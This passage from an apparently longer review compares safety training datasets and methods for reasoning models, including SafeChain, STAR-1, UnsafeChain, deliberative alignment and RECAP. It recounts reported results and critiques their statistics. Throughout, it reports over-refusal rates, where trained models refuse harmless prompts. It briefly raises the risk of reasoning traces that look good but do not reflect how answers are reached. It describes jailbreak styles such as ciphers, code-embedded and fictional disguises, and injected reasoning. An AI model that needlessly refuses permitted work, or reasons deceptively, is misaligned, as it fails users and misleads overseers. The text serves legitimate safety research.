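| UnsafeChain, random 1,000 | 7.0 | 37.2 | 44.3 | 95.0 |
| UnsafeChain, selected 1,000 | 9.0 | 35.2 | 47.7 | 96.0 |
| UnsafeChain, full | 48.0 | 64.8 | 53.0 | 93.5 |

The 1.0% for the smallest starting model on JailbreakBench is probably an error. Wang, Tu and colleagues measured 19% for the same model on that benchmark, and every version that Tomar and colleagues trained scored at least 44%, including versions whose scores on the other tests barely changed.

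A smaller problem is that the before and after figures in the StrongREJECT column seem to come from different sets of prompts. The percentages for the 7B and 8B starting models and their SafeChain versions are only possible with 313 prompts (31.95%, for example, is 100 out of 313), while the other rows fit the 100 held-out prompts.

The paper also limits responses to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the code in its appendix sets the limit at 512. Either limit is very short for reasoning models and would cut off many traces before the answer. This may be why the 7B starting model solved only 50.5% of MATH-500, compared with 83.4% in the SafeChain paper and 86.2% in the STAR-1 paper. If so, many of the safety labels apply to unfinished traces, and a dataset that teaches short traces could improve mathematics and code scores just by letting the model finish within the limit.

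### The failed reproduction of SafeChain

Before comparing the datasets, Tomar and colleagues tried to reproduce SafeChain's published results.

| Model and test | Original result | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, StrongREJECT | 36.4% → 53.4% | 31.9% → 26.5% |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% → 61.2% | 60.8% → 62.4% |
| 8B, StrongREJECT | 46.6% → 62.3% | 31.6% → 42.5% |
| 8B, WildJailbreak | 48.8% → 62.8% | 64.8% → 68.0% |

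The 7B model's safe rate on StrongREJECT went down where the original had gone up by 17 points. Tomar and colleagues offer six possible causes:

- random variation in sampled responses
- the shorter token limit, 1,024 instead of 8,192
- no access to the original subset of 250 StrongREJECT prompts
- LoRA instead of training all the weights
- missing details of how the original team had set up Llama Guard
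- different hardware

Sampling and the missing subset are unlikely to explain the table. Its figures come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The missing subset may be a misunderstanding, because Jiang and colleagues describe 310 StrongREJECT prompts and 250 from WildJailbreak. The token limit and the judge are more likely explanations. The starting models' scores already differed from the original ones by up to 16 points before fine-tuning, so LoRA can't have caused that difference.

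Tomar and colleagues also suggest that training only on WildJailbreak prompts made the Qwen-based 7B model less safe on StrongREJECT, but the evidence is weak, since the 5.4-point fall has a standard error of about 3.6. There is much stronger evidence of a disagreement with the original. The two gains differ by 22 points, with a standard error of about 5, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. Wang, Tu and colleagues had also trained the 7B model on SafeChain and got a result close to the original, a rise from 36.1% to 64.9%.

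STAR-1 did even worse in the head-to-head test, compared with its own paper. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Test | STAR-1 paper | Head-to-head test |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 36.1% → 99.0% | 31.9% → 31.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 37.0% → 98.0% | 52.0% → 54.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 50.0% → 87.6% | 60.8% → 65.2% |
| WildChat | 58.4% → 88.4% | 95.5% → 95.5% |

The most likely explanation is that the head-to-head runs on 1,000 items hardly trained the model. Wang, Tu and colleagues trained all the weights and passed through the data five times. Tomar and colleagues used LoRA with the same learning rate, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, and passed through the data only twice. They note that all three 1,000-item datasets left the models close to where they started.

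LoRA alone doesn't have this effect. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned with LoRA in *STAR-S*, and STAR-1 brought their 14-billion-parameter distilled model to a 98.6% safe rate on plain harmful requests. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) adjusts more carefully for STAR-1's small size, doubling the number of passes through the dataset for its comparison.

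The comparison used the same settings for every dataset, so UnsafeChain, with 13,604 items, provided almost 14 times as much training as STAR-1, with 1,000. SafeChain provided even more but produced little gain, so the amount of training can't fully explain the results. Still, the comparison doesn't show which dataset is better when each is trained with settings suited to it.

### Recounting the wins

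The abstract attributes the 21 wins to UnsafeChain in general, but in the text they are the selected subset's wins over STAR-1, alongside 14 losses and one tie. Even if that count were right, the difference would not be statistically significant (sign test, p ≈ 0.31).

The printed tables don't give that count, however. They have 12 columns of scores for each of three models, which makes 36 cells. A recount gives:

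| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Sign test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected subset v. STAR-1, as stated | 21 | 14 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Selected subset v. STAR-1, recounted | 15 | 17 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Full UnsafeChain v. STAR-1, recounted | 25 | 10 | 1 | 0.017 |

The full dataset does better than both STAR-1 and SafeChain in 22 cells, so the abstract's figure of 21 may come from a similar comparison. But the selected subset didn't beat STAR-1 in this test, and the paper's argument about data quality relies on the claim that it did.

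The p-value of 0.017 for the full dataset is too low, because one training run supplies 12 cells at a time and their outcomes may be correlated. If the outcomes of each pair of cells had a correlation of 0.3, 25 wins out of 35 would be only 0.8 standard deviations above an even split.

Only 12 of the 36 cells are safe rates. Another 18 measure mathematics, code or factual accuracy, and the remaining six rate alignment and coherence on general prompts. On the 12 safe rates, the selected subset beats STAR-1 on 5 and loses on 7. The full dataset beats STAR-1 on 10 and loses on 2, including 4 wins and 2 losses on the OOD benchmarks.

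### Where UnsafeChain's gains appeared

The size of the gains is more informative than the number of wins. This table shows the change in safe rate after training on the full UnsafeChain, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Model | StrongREJECT (in-distribution) | WildJailbreak (in-distribution) | JailbreakBench (OOD) | WildChat (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | +17.4 (5.6) | +12.4 (4.0) | +6.7 (7.0) | −0.5 (2.2) |
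| 7B | +26.1 (5.6) | +14.0 (4.1) | +0.3 (7.1) | +2.0 (1.8) |
| 1.5B | +39.0 (5.8) | +26.4 (4.3) | – | −1.5 (2.3) |

The paper doesn't give results for each prompt, so these standard errors are unpaired and probably somewhat too large. The JailbreakBench errors were calculated on the assumption that the scores come from 100 separate prompts. The table leaves out the 1.5B model's JailbreakBench gain because of the suspicious starting rate.

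All six in-distribution gains are at least three standard errors above zero, while all five out-of-distribution gains are less than two. WildChat had almost no room for improvement, so JailbreakBench is the only real test of transfer here. It can also be fairly compared with StrongREJECT, since both contain plainly worded harmful requests and neither starting rate is near the ceiling. The transfer gap between them is 25.7 points for the 7B model (95% interval about 8 to 43) and 10.7 points for the 8B model (about −7 to 28, which includes zero).

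Comparing datasets directly avoids the problem with the 1.5B starting rate, because all the versions began from the same model. Averaged over the three models, the full UnsafeChain's lead was:

| Compared with | Two in-distribution safety sets | Two OOD safety sets |
|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 19.9 points | 0.9 points |
| SafeChain | 18.1 points | 0.1 points |

UnsafeChain's safety advantage was therefore almost entirely on benchmarks that had supplied its training prompts. SafeChain also includes WildJailbreak prompts, so familiarity with the source alone can't explain UnsafeChain's lead over SafeChain on that benchmark. The lead could come from the harder prompts, from GPT-4.1's responses or from both. Tomar and colleagues conclude that correcting unsafe responses helps a model generalise to new attacks, but these figures don't show that UnsafeChain does this better than the other datasets.

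### Tests by other researchers

Zhang, Loye and colleagues used 50 harmful questions to test the released STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models and their own models, which they trained on 1,000 firm refusals of hand-disguised requests. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, except in the last column, which shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Plain questions | Persuasive rewordings | Revising attack | Over-refusal |
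|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B**, starting model | 60 | 64 | 66 | 0.8 |
| STAR-1 | 0 | 14 | 42 | 34.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 36.0 |
| Firm refusals, 1,000 items | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6.7 |
| **32B**, starting model | 36 | 56 | 64 | 2.0 |
| STAR-1 | 0 | 12 | 46 | 12.4 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16.0 |
| Firm refusals, 1,000 items | 0 | 2 | 8 | 7.3 |

Training on STAR-1 removed every unsafe response to plain questions, but more than 40% of the revising attacks still succeeded at both model sizes. RealSafe-R1 carried over much better. Its results differ from those of the firm refusals by only one or two questions in either direction, except on over-refusal. The over-refusal comparison favours the firm refusals because their training data included 100 XSTest prompts, so the other 150 were in-distribution for them but out-of-distribution for the other models.

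Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with more ways of disguising harmful requests. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models and measured how often the models responded safely to two sets of plain harmful requests and six sets of jailbreak prompts.

| Training data | Distilled R1, plain | Distilled R1, jailbreaks | Qwen3, plain | Qwen3, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 21.9% | 93.6% | 20.8% |
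| SafeChain | 79.2% | 55.2% | 76.6% | 33.4% |
| STAR-1 | 98.6% | 56.6% | 99.5% | 62.5% |
| RealSafe instruction | 99.7% | 84.2% | 100.0% | 86.2% |

The SafeChain averages here are calculated from the paper's individual scores, because its printed averages for jailbreaks (58.1% and 23.7%) don't match them. The last row uses data that Wu and colleagues generated with the RealSafe instruction, not the released dataset. One of the six jailbreak sets comes from WildJailbreak, so it is in-distribution for SafeChain.

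STAR-1's safety training transferred very unevenly, which its averages don't show. With STAR-1, the distilled model's safe rate was 99.8% for requests wrapped in nested fictional scenes but 24.4% for encrypted requests embedded in code.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a different shift, in which prompts split a harmful aim into fragments that the model has to piece together. STAR-1 raised the 7B model's safe rate from 72% to 100% on direct requests, and from 34.2% to 55.0% when the model had to infer the aim. Over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 36.4%. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that STAR-1 lowered a newer 8-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score from 67.55 to 49.89 on OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal.

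Some of STAR-1's gain on unfamiliar prompts may therefore come from general caution. Wang, Tu and colleagues tried to reduce this caution by adding as many as 915 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. The average score for not over-refusing rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the average safe rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Models trained on SafeChain over-refuse little but are less safe, as we might expect when more than half of the dataset is harmless requests. SafeChain may also harm reasoning more than its makers hoped. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found a noticeable loss on hard mathematics after SafeChain training and almost none after STAR-1 training.

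### Do hard prompts help?

The argument for hard prompts is that a model has to train on requests it currently gets wrong. The UnsafeChain paper's fairest test of this compares its selected subset with its random one, which has the same size and source of responses. The selected subset did better by an average of 3.6 points on the in-distribution safety sets and 0.9 points on the out-of-distribution ones. It won 8 of 12 safety comparisons, lost 3 and tied 1, a result that could easily occur by chance.

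Even the in-distribution difference may not come from the prompts' hardness. The selected subset has 126 StrongREJECT prompts, while a random sample of 1,000 items would contain about 16. Extra training on prompts from that source could easily account for a better StrongREJECT score. Separating the two explanations would require easy and hard prompts from the same sources in the same proportions, with GPT-4.1 writing all the responses.

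Zhang, Loye and colleagues show that difficult prompts aren't enough by themselves. All their datasets used the same pool of harmful questions in hand-written disguises, and only the responses differed. This table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses over four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters:

| Responses in the training data | Plain questions | Persuasive rewordings | Revising attack |
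|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 36.5 | 64.0 | 76.0 |
| R1's ordinary safe responses | 10.5 | 49.0 | 63.0 |
| R1 with the RealSafe instruction | 1.5 | 7.0 | 26.0 |
| R1 with an instruction to refuse firmly | 1.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| Short traces from GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Checklist of harm categories | 5.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Refusal with an empty trace | 30.0 | 26.0 | 38.5 |

Training on R1's ordinary responses again helped most on plain questions. Training on firmer responses to the same kinds of prompt helped more on disguised questions than on plain ones, partly because the plain questions had less room for improvement. The reasoning traces didn't need to be long, but empty traces worked badly on three of the four models.

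The team traced much of the problem to what they call weak vacillation, in which the model decides not to give the harmful content but considers going along with the rest of the prompt. For example, it won't explain how to build a bomb, but it may still write the scene in the requested detective style. Such a response is safe, so a safety filter keeps it. Filtering raised the share of training responses with weak vacillation from 33% to 66% because it removed other kinds of faulty response.

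They tested the explanation with three training sets of 250 items. Removing all the risky patterns they had identified except weak vacillation did not lower the 7B model's attack success rate of 45%. Removing weak vacillation as well lowered it to 21%. This is better evidence than a comparison between finished datasets, because the size and source of the data stayed the same. It also suggests a weakness in SafeChain's method, which accepts any response that Llama Guard classifies as safe. But nobody has measured how common weak vacillation is in SafeChain, so it is only a plausible reason for the dataset's modest results.

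### Is a small dataset enough?

The case for small, well-chosen data is stronger than the case for hard prompts. Wang, Tu and colleagues trained the 7B model on samples of different size and quality:

| Training data | Average safe rate | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 50.0% |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 67.1% | 63.6% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| STAR-1 method, 1,000 items with middling marks | 83.9% | 74.0% |
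| STAR-1 | 93.3% | 87.6% |

Training on forty times as much SafeChain data raised the average by only 3.5 points. Choosing top-scoring examples instead of middling ones raised it by 9.4 points without changing the dataset's size, with a larger gain on WildJailbreak. The reasoning traces also mattered, since removing them from STAR-1 and training on the answers alone lowered the safe rate on WildJailbreak from 87.6% to 66.4%, a bigger drop than on any of the other three tests.

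Zhang, Loye and colleagues also found that about 1,000 safety examples were enough. Their models did much better with 1,000 examples than with 100, and training on 1,000 firm refusals worked about as well against disguised questions as training on RealSafe-R1's 15,000 items. They found that too low a learning rate left the attack success rate much higher, which fits the suspicion that the head-to-head test undertrained the models given small datasets.

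A small dataset can produce safety that carries over to disguised requests, but STAR-1's selection method doesn't guarantee it. Training on examples with high marks for following a policy gave near-perfect results on plain requests but left large failures on disguised ones. The datasets that did better on disguised requests combined disguised training prompts with clear refusals. No experiment here varies those two features independently, so we can't say how much the disguised prompts contributed. We also can't be sure of the smaller differences between datasets, because these comparisons mostly rest on a single training run for each model and dataset.

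## Training on written rules and by reinforcement

SafeChain, STAR-1 and UnsafeChain all train a model to imitate finished responses. A developer could instead teach the model the rules behind those responses, or reward it for good responses it writes itself. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, announced in December 2024 and used on o1 and its successors, does both.

### Deliberative alignment step by step

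OpenAI begins with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the rest of the process:

1. OpenAI sorts its training prompts by safety category and puts the relevant part of its safety specification in front of each one.
2. The model writes a trace that discusses the rules, then an answer.
3. A reward model that can also see the rules scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
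4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts, which leaves only the user's request, the trace and the answer.
5. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on these items. The traces still refer to the rules but the prompts no longer contain them, so the model has to learn to recall them.
6. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes new responses and the same reward model scores them with the rules in view.

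No person writes or labels the responses. In *Deliberative Alignment*, the paper behind the announcement, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) found that SFT gave the model a strong habit of reasoning about safety and that RL then refined it. According to the commentary *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, OpenAI selects for good reasoning traces only in the SFT stage. Rewarding traces during RL could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but has little to do with how it reaches its answer.

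STAR-1 is close to a public copy of the first five steps, without the RL stage.

### What OpenAI's own tests leave unchecked

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT's jailbreak prompts and XSTest's harmless ones. Of the four models, o1 had the best combination of resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. OpenAI's announcement includes a sample trace for a request, written in a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, for an untraceable way to take payments. The user also tells the model not to print the decoded message. In the trace, o1 decodes the request, identifies it as an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses.

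That trace shows how the method could work on a disguised request, but not that the behaviour transferred, because OpenAI's safety data might have included encoded requests. OpenAI tested encoded and non-English prompts and reports "strong generalization" to out-of-distribution (OOD) scenarios. The announcement doesn't say how often the model responded safely to those prompts before or after training, so readers can't calculate a transfer gap.

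Even with the rates, outsiders would have to trust that the test prompts are out-of-distribution (OOD). They can't search OpenAI's training prompts for near-duplicates of the test prompts, or run the helpful-only starting model to see what it already refused. Comparing o1 with other companies' models doesn't help either, because those models differ from it in size, data and many other ways.

*On Deliberative Alignment*, a critical commentary, adds that the jailbreaks in these tests were designed to work on models without this training. An attacker who studies o1 would look for prompts that mislead its reasoning about the rules. The commentary also raises a concern about using a model to judge outputs inside its own training loop. OpenAI checks the results against human judgements afterwards, which should catch errors that people can recognise. But a shared misreading of an ambiguous rule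 could pass through both the filter and the reward.

### Why rules might transfer better than examples

OpenAI blames many failures of ordinary safety training on two things: models have to answer at once, and they have to work out the rules from labelled examples. Spelled out, the argument that written rules should transfer better needs at least five premises:

1. In ordinary safety training, the model sees examples of right responses but not the rules that make them right.
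2. Many rules fit the same examples, including bad ones such as "refuse if the prompt mentions a bomb". A model that has learned a bad one will fail on unfamiliar prompts.
3. A written rule covers cases that the examples don't.
4. A model can learn the rules well enough to recall them when they are not in its prompt.
5. Given time to reason, the model will see what an unfamiliar prompt is really asking, apply the right rule and act on its conclusion.

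The first premise is true of most earlier methods. The second has decent support. For example, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that refusal training leads models to rely on superficial shortcuts. Whether the third is true depends on the rules. A rule against "facilitating wrongdoing" covers a fraud request written in cipher, but the model must still decide whether a crime novelist's question counts.

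The fourth premise is more doubtful than it looks. After OpenAI deletes the specification, the model trains only on examples, even though the traces in them mention rules. It could learn to write a paragraph about policy before refusing the kinds of prompt it has seen, without learning to apply the policy to other kinds. If this happens at least some of the time, we would expect failures like STAR-1's on encrypted requests embedded in code. That failure could also mean that the fifth premise didn't hold, if the model couldn't work out what the request was.

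To test the argument directly, researchers would train one model on traces that cite rules and another on traces that don't, with the same prompts and equally firm refusals. The closest experiment so far is by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, who varied only the responses. Their checklist of harm categories did better than firm refusals against the attack that revises its prompts, but worse on plain questions, and a list of categories is much less detailed than a specification. RealSafe-R1, which used an instruction to look for risks and refuse, did far better than the policy-based STAR-1 on disguised requests. Written rules are evidently not necessary for good transfer, and nobody has shown in a controlled comparison how much they add.

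### What survives from the starting model

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that models trained on rule-based traces often don't apply the rules every time they get the same prompt, which suggests that they haven't learned the rules thoroughly.

The researchers used the 41,000 prompts from which the STAR-1 team had selected its 1,000. Seven teacher reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, generated traces with the safety policies included in the prompt. The researchers then removed the policies, filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, and trained six ordinary chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the remaining responses. They also tried adding RL after this training. They tested the models on StrongREJECT, the WildJailbreak test set and DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet.

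Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students. The choice of teacher strongly affected general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general knowledge and school mathematics when it learned from the smallest teacher's traces.

The researchers then drew eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts that had drawn an unsafe response on a single try, more than half of the eight responses were safe. To find out what set the unsafe ones apart, they measured how far the trained model had moved from its starting model at each word of a response:

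average divergence = (1/L) × sum over the L words of KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next word and grows as they differ. (Strictly, L counts tokens.) The divergence was lower on unsafe responses than on safe ones. The models' internal activations at the end of a response separated the two groups more clearly, and the activations for unsafe responses were again closer to the starting model's.

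They used this to choose among the eight responses, taking the one whose activations were least like the starting model's. Averaged over all 42 pairs of teacher and student, this lowered the attack success rate by 28% on DAN, 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT. Choosing at random changed it by less than 3%. After RL, the method still lowered the three rates by 22%, 35% and 48%, so RL had not removed the pattern. The method also reduced performance by a relative 7.6% in school mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, more than the "minimal" loss the abstract describes. A user would also have to wait for eight responses instead of one.

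Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the starting model. That is plausible, but the measurements also fit another explanation. Only the trained model has learned the style of reasoning about policy, so a response without it will look more like the starting model's, whatever caused the lapse. The experiment does establish that training on rule-based traces can leave a model that refuses a prompt on some tries and complies with it on others.

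The finding applies only partly to OpenAI's models. The students were small and learned to reason and to refuse at the same time, and their training updated only a small set of added weights. OpenAI's starting model could already reason, wrote its own traces and went through a large amount of RL. But it was a helpful-only model with no safety training, while the students were chat models that had presumably had some. If starting behaviour does persist, OpenAI's model had more unsafe behaviour to keep.

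### The case for reinforcement learning

In SFT, the model trains only on good traces, usually written by another model. On a new prompt, it has to continue its own trace, which may have started badly. RL trains on the model's own traces, including bad ones, and makes the bad ones less likely. Because RL doesn't prescribe the wording of a trace, it should also disturb the model's other abilities less than SFT does.

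*Beyond SFT* (December 2025) starts with evidence that the gains from SFT depend heavily on the starting model. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1, training on STAR-1 raised the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1's score by 0.39. It raised the score of Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, a small IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Granite started higher, but the distilled R1 overtook it, so a ceiling can't fully explain Granite's smaller gain. The paper suggests that STAR-1's traces suited the distilled model but not Granite, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote them and the distilled model had already learned from R1. In support, it shows that the distilled model predicted the least predictable words in STAR-1's text better than Granite did.

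The gains also varied by dataset. When the starting model was the distilled R1, STAR-1 helped in every category of harm, while SafeChain lowered the score for explicit content from 0.52 to 0.49. Even STAR-1 noticeably reduced accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

For RL, the paper uses an algorithm called REINFORCE++ to maximise the expected reward:

maximise E[R(x, t + y)]

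Here x is the prompt, t the trace, y the answer and R a score for safety. This rewards the trace as well as the answer, unlike the RL stage of deliberative alignment. The method keeps each update small and penalises the model for drifting from a reference model. A comparison on the distilled R1 used STAR-1 for both SFT and RL. SFT made the model much safer on AIR-Bench and left its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition about the same, while RL improved both. The paper reports stronger and steadier safety gains from RL than from SFT across three model families, and attributes them to a reduction in unsafe exploration in the traces.

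A more detailed comparison comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. Their main subject is a method called RECAP, but they also trained the same models on the same 5,000 prompts with ordinary SFT and ordinary RL. Of these prompts, 1,000 were harmful requests from a dataset called BeaverTails, 1,000 were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 3,000 were mathematics problems. This table shows the averages of three runs, in percent:

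| Model and training | StrongREJECT, plain | WildJailbreak | Fortress jailbreaks | XSTest helpfulness | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B**, starting model | 57.8 | 24.4 | 60.8 | 90.4 | 70.0 |
| SFT | 73.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 63.3 |
| Ordinary RL | 96.8 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 78.0 | 66.7 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 91.9 | 70.0 |
| **14B**, starting model | 68.7 | 34.4 | 57.9 | 96.0 | 86.7 |
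| SFT | 85.4 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Ordinary RL | 99.0 | 77.6 | 67.9 | 96.8 | 86.7 |
| RECAP | 99.0 | 91.7 | 80.2 | 96.8 | 86.7 |

Ordinary RL beat SFT by 23 and 14 points on plain harmful requests, which resemble the training prompts. On jailbreaks, which disguise the harmful request, RL was ahead by 1 and 8 points on WildJailbreak but behind by 5 and 7 on Fortress. So RL did much better than SFT on prompts like those in training, but it didn't clearly make the safe behaviour carry over any further. It also reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's helpfulness on harmless prompts by 12 points, slightly more than SFT did.

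RL with the right reward can still improve behavior in situations well outside its training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of an ordinary RL data mixture with conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness and caution. Each conversation came with its own written criteria for a good response, so this too is training on written standards. They trained a baseline model on the ordinary mixture alone, using the same amount of compute. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average. After a correction for multiple tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 regressions were significant.

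In a stricter version, the 5% of the data that differed contained only health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health. This is unusually good evidence of transfer, because both models used the same compute and shared the other 95% of their data. It doesn't show that RL transfers better than SFT, since both models had RL. The evidence also comes from a company testing its own models, partly on internal evaluations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studied teaching values through documents before RL, and found that more RL had a larger effect than the documents on out-of-distribution tests.

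### Practice at recovering from bad reasoning

RECAP trains a model to recover from bad reasoning that it is given. Peng and colleagues first showed how much the start of a reasoning trace can affect a model's safety. They took the first 200 words of traces from the least safe distilled R1 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and had four larger distilled models continue from them. The four models' average safe rate on StrongREJECT fell from 58% to 37%. The largest, which had been the safest, fell from 72% to 35%. When the smallest model continued from the safest model's words, its safe rate rose from 14% to 51%.

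During training, RECAP inserts about 500 words of bad reasoning at the start of the trace for half of the safety prompts. With a harmful request, the inserted text leans towards helping. With a harmless one, it leans towards refusing. The model continues the trace and answers, and the reward for these prompts depends only on the answer, so the model has to change direction to earn it. The update then covers only the words that the model wrote:

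update = sum over words after the inserted text of (advantage × change in log-probability)

This simplifies the full formula, which also limits the size of each step. The advantage is the same as in DeepSeek's recipe. Leaving out the inserted words keeps training from adjusting the probability of reasoning that the model didn't write. The harmful openings came from a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1. The overcautious ones came from the same model after fine-tuning on STAR-1, which tends to cause over-refusal.

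Compared with ordinary RL, RECAP raised the safe rate on the two jailbreak sets by 12 to 18 points. No bad reasoning was in those test prompts, so the benefit extended beyond the situation the model had practised. The team also tried five attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model that were absent from training:

| Attack | Starting model | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as code, text string | 29.8% | 63.1% | 84.8% |
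| Request disguised as code, list | 21.9% | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| Request disguised as code, stack | 16.2% | 51.9% | 78.9% |
| Request rewritten inside a harmless scene | 27.9% | 61.2% | 84.0% |
| Added text found by automatic search | 30.2% | 71.0% | 88.1% |

These figures are rates of safe responses, so even RECAP let through 12% to 21% of the attacks, compared with 0.3% of plain requests. The three code disguises are variants of one attack, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

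RECAP also remained effective when an attacker controlled the reasoning trace. When the whole trace was replaced with harmful reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model responded safely to 98.1% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 70.3% after ordinary RL. It was still safe on 97.4% when the same bad opening was inserted three times, with an instruction to start afresh between insertions.

The best evidence for why the method works comes from an experiment that varied the source of the openings. Compared with ordinary RL on the same harmful prompts, inserting safe reasoning made the model less safe, while inserting unsafe reasoning made it safer. With a safe opening, the model can earn the reward by continuing, so it doesn't learn to find the safe path itself. Safety also fell when the team inserted bad openings for every harmful prompt instead of half, apparently because the model no longer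 practised starting a trace on its own.

RECAP left AIME accuracy unchanged and slightly improved helpfulness on harmless prompts, and its responses were about as long as those from ordinary RL. But 60% of the training prompts were mathematics problems, so this doesn't show that the safety part of the training is harmless to reasoning. SafeChain and STAR-1, which the team also tested, had no mathematics problems in their training data. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so the difference between 66.7% and 70.0% is a single problem.

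### Changing the examples instead

SFT data can also include examples of self-correction. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a "snowball effect" in *AdvChain*, in which a small wrong step early in a trace grows until the model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They attribute this to training on perfect traces, which contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. Their dataset includes temptation-correction items, in which the trace starts to go along with a harmful request, then identifies the problem and changes course. For the message to the aunt, such a trace might start with a plan for a fake alert from her bank, then identify this as fraud. The dataset also includes hesitation-correction items, in which the trace starts towards refusing a harmless request, then concludes that nothing is wrong with it.

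Zhu, Wu and colleagues trained a distilled R1 and a Qwen3 model on 1,000 such items, updating all the weights over five passes through the data. They compared the results with STAR-1, SafeChain, UnsafeChain and the 15,000-item RealSafe-R1. They report much better resistance to jailbreaks and to tampering with the reasoning trace, less over-refusal, and no loss of reasoning ability.

Comparing finished datasets can't show that the corrections caused this, because the prompts and the writers of the traces differ too. The RECAP experiment on safe and unsafe openings makes the explanation more plausible, since it changed only the opening. SFT carries a risk that RECAP avoids. It trains a model to imitate the whole trace, including the mistake before the correction, unless the developer excludes that mistake from the training loss.

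ThinkSafe, proposed by Lee and colleagues, instead uses a frozen copy of the starting model to write all the traces. For harmful prompts only, the team adds an instruction stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. Llama Guard 3 removes unsafe responses, and the team then uses SFT to train the model on the rest without the instruction. This resembles deliberative alignment with a single sentence in place of the specification.

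The theoretical argument is that a model loses less of its ability when it trains on text close to what it would write anyway. Let p be the model's own distribution of responses to a prompt, α the share that pass the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of those that pass. For any other distribution r of passing responses:

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the unavoidable distance added by requiring responses to pass the filter. The second is zero only when r is p⁺, so the model's own filtered responses are the closest possible target. Traces from another model add to the distance, even if that model is the same size. For harmless prompts, if 95% of the model's responses pass, average accuracy on the filtered responses is guaranteed to differ from the original by at most 5 points. This guarantee covers only the training data, and fine-tuning can still damage the model.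 The instruction to refuse also moves the traces for harmful prompts away from p⁺, and Lee and colleagues can show that the total distance is smaller than with an outside teacher only under certain conditions.

They used SafeChain's prompts, which makes SafeChain a useful comparison. All columns are percentages, and lower is better except in the last.

| Model and training | HarmBench, harmful | StrongREJECT, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmful | Over-refusal | Reasoning average |
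|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 0.6B**, starting model | 68.4 | 66.5 | 52.8 | 5.2 | 45.0 |
| SafeChain | 58.6 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 0.0 | 39.9 |
| STAR-1 | 56.6 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 22.4 | 41.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 40.4 | 33.9 | 38.0 | 6.4 | 44.0 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B**, starting model | 52.7 | 36.1 | 51.1 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| SafeChain | 47.3 | 57.5 | 43.9 | 1.6 | 60.9 |
| STAR-1 | 37.4 | 7.7 | 46.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 28.7 | 9.6 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

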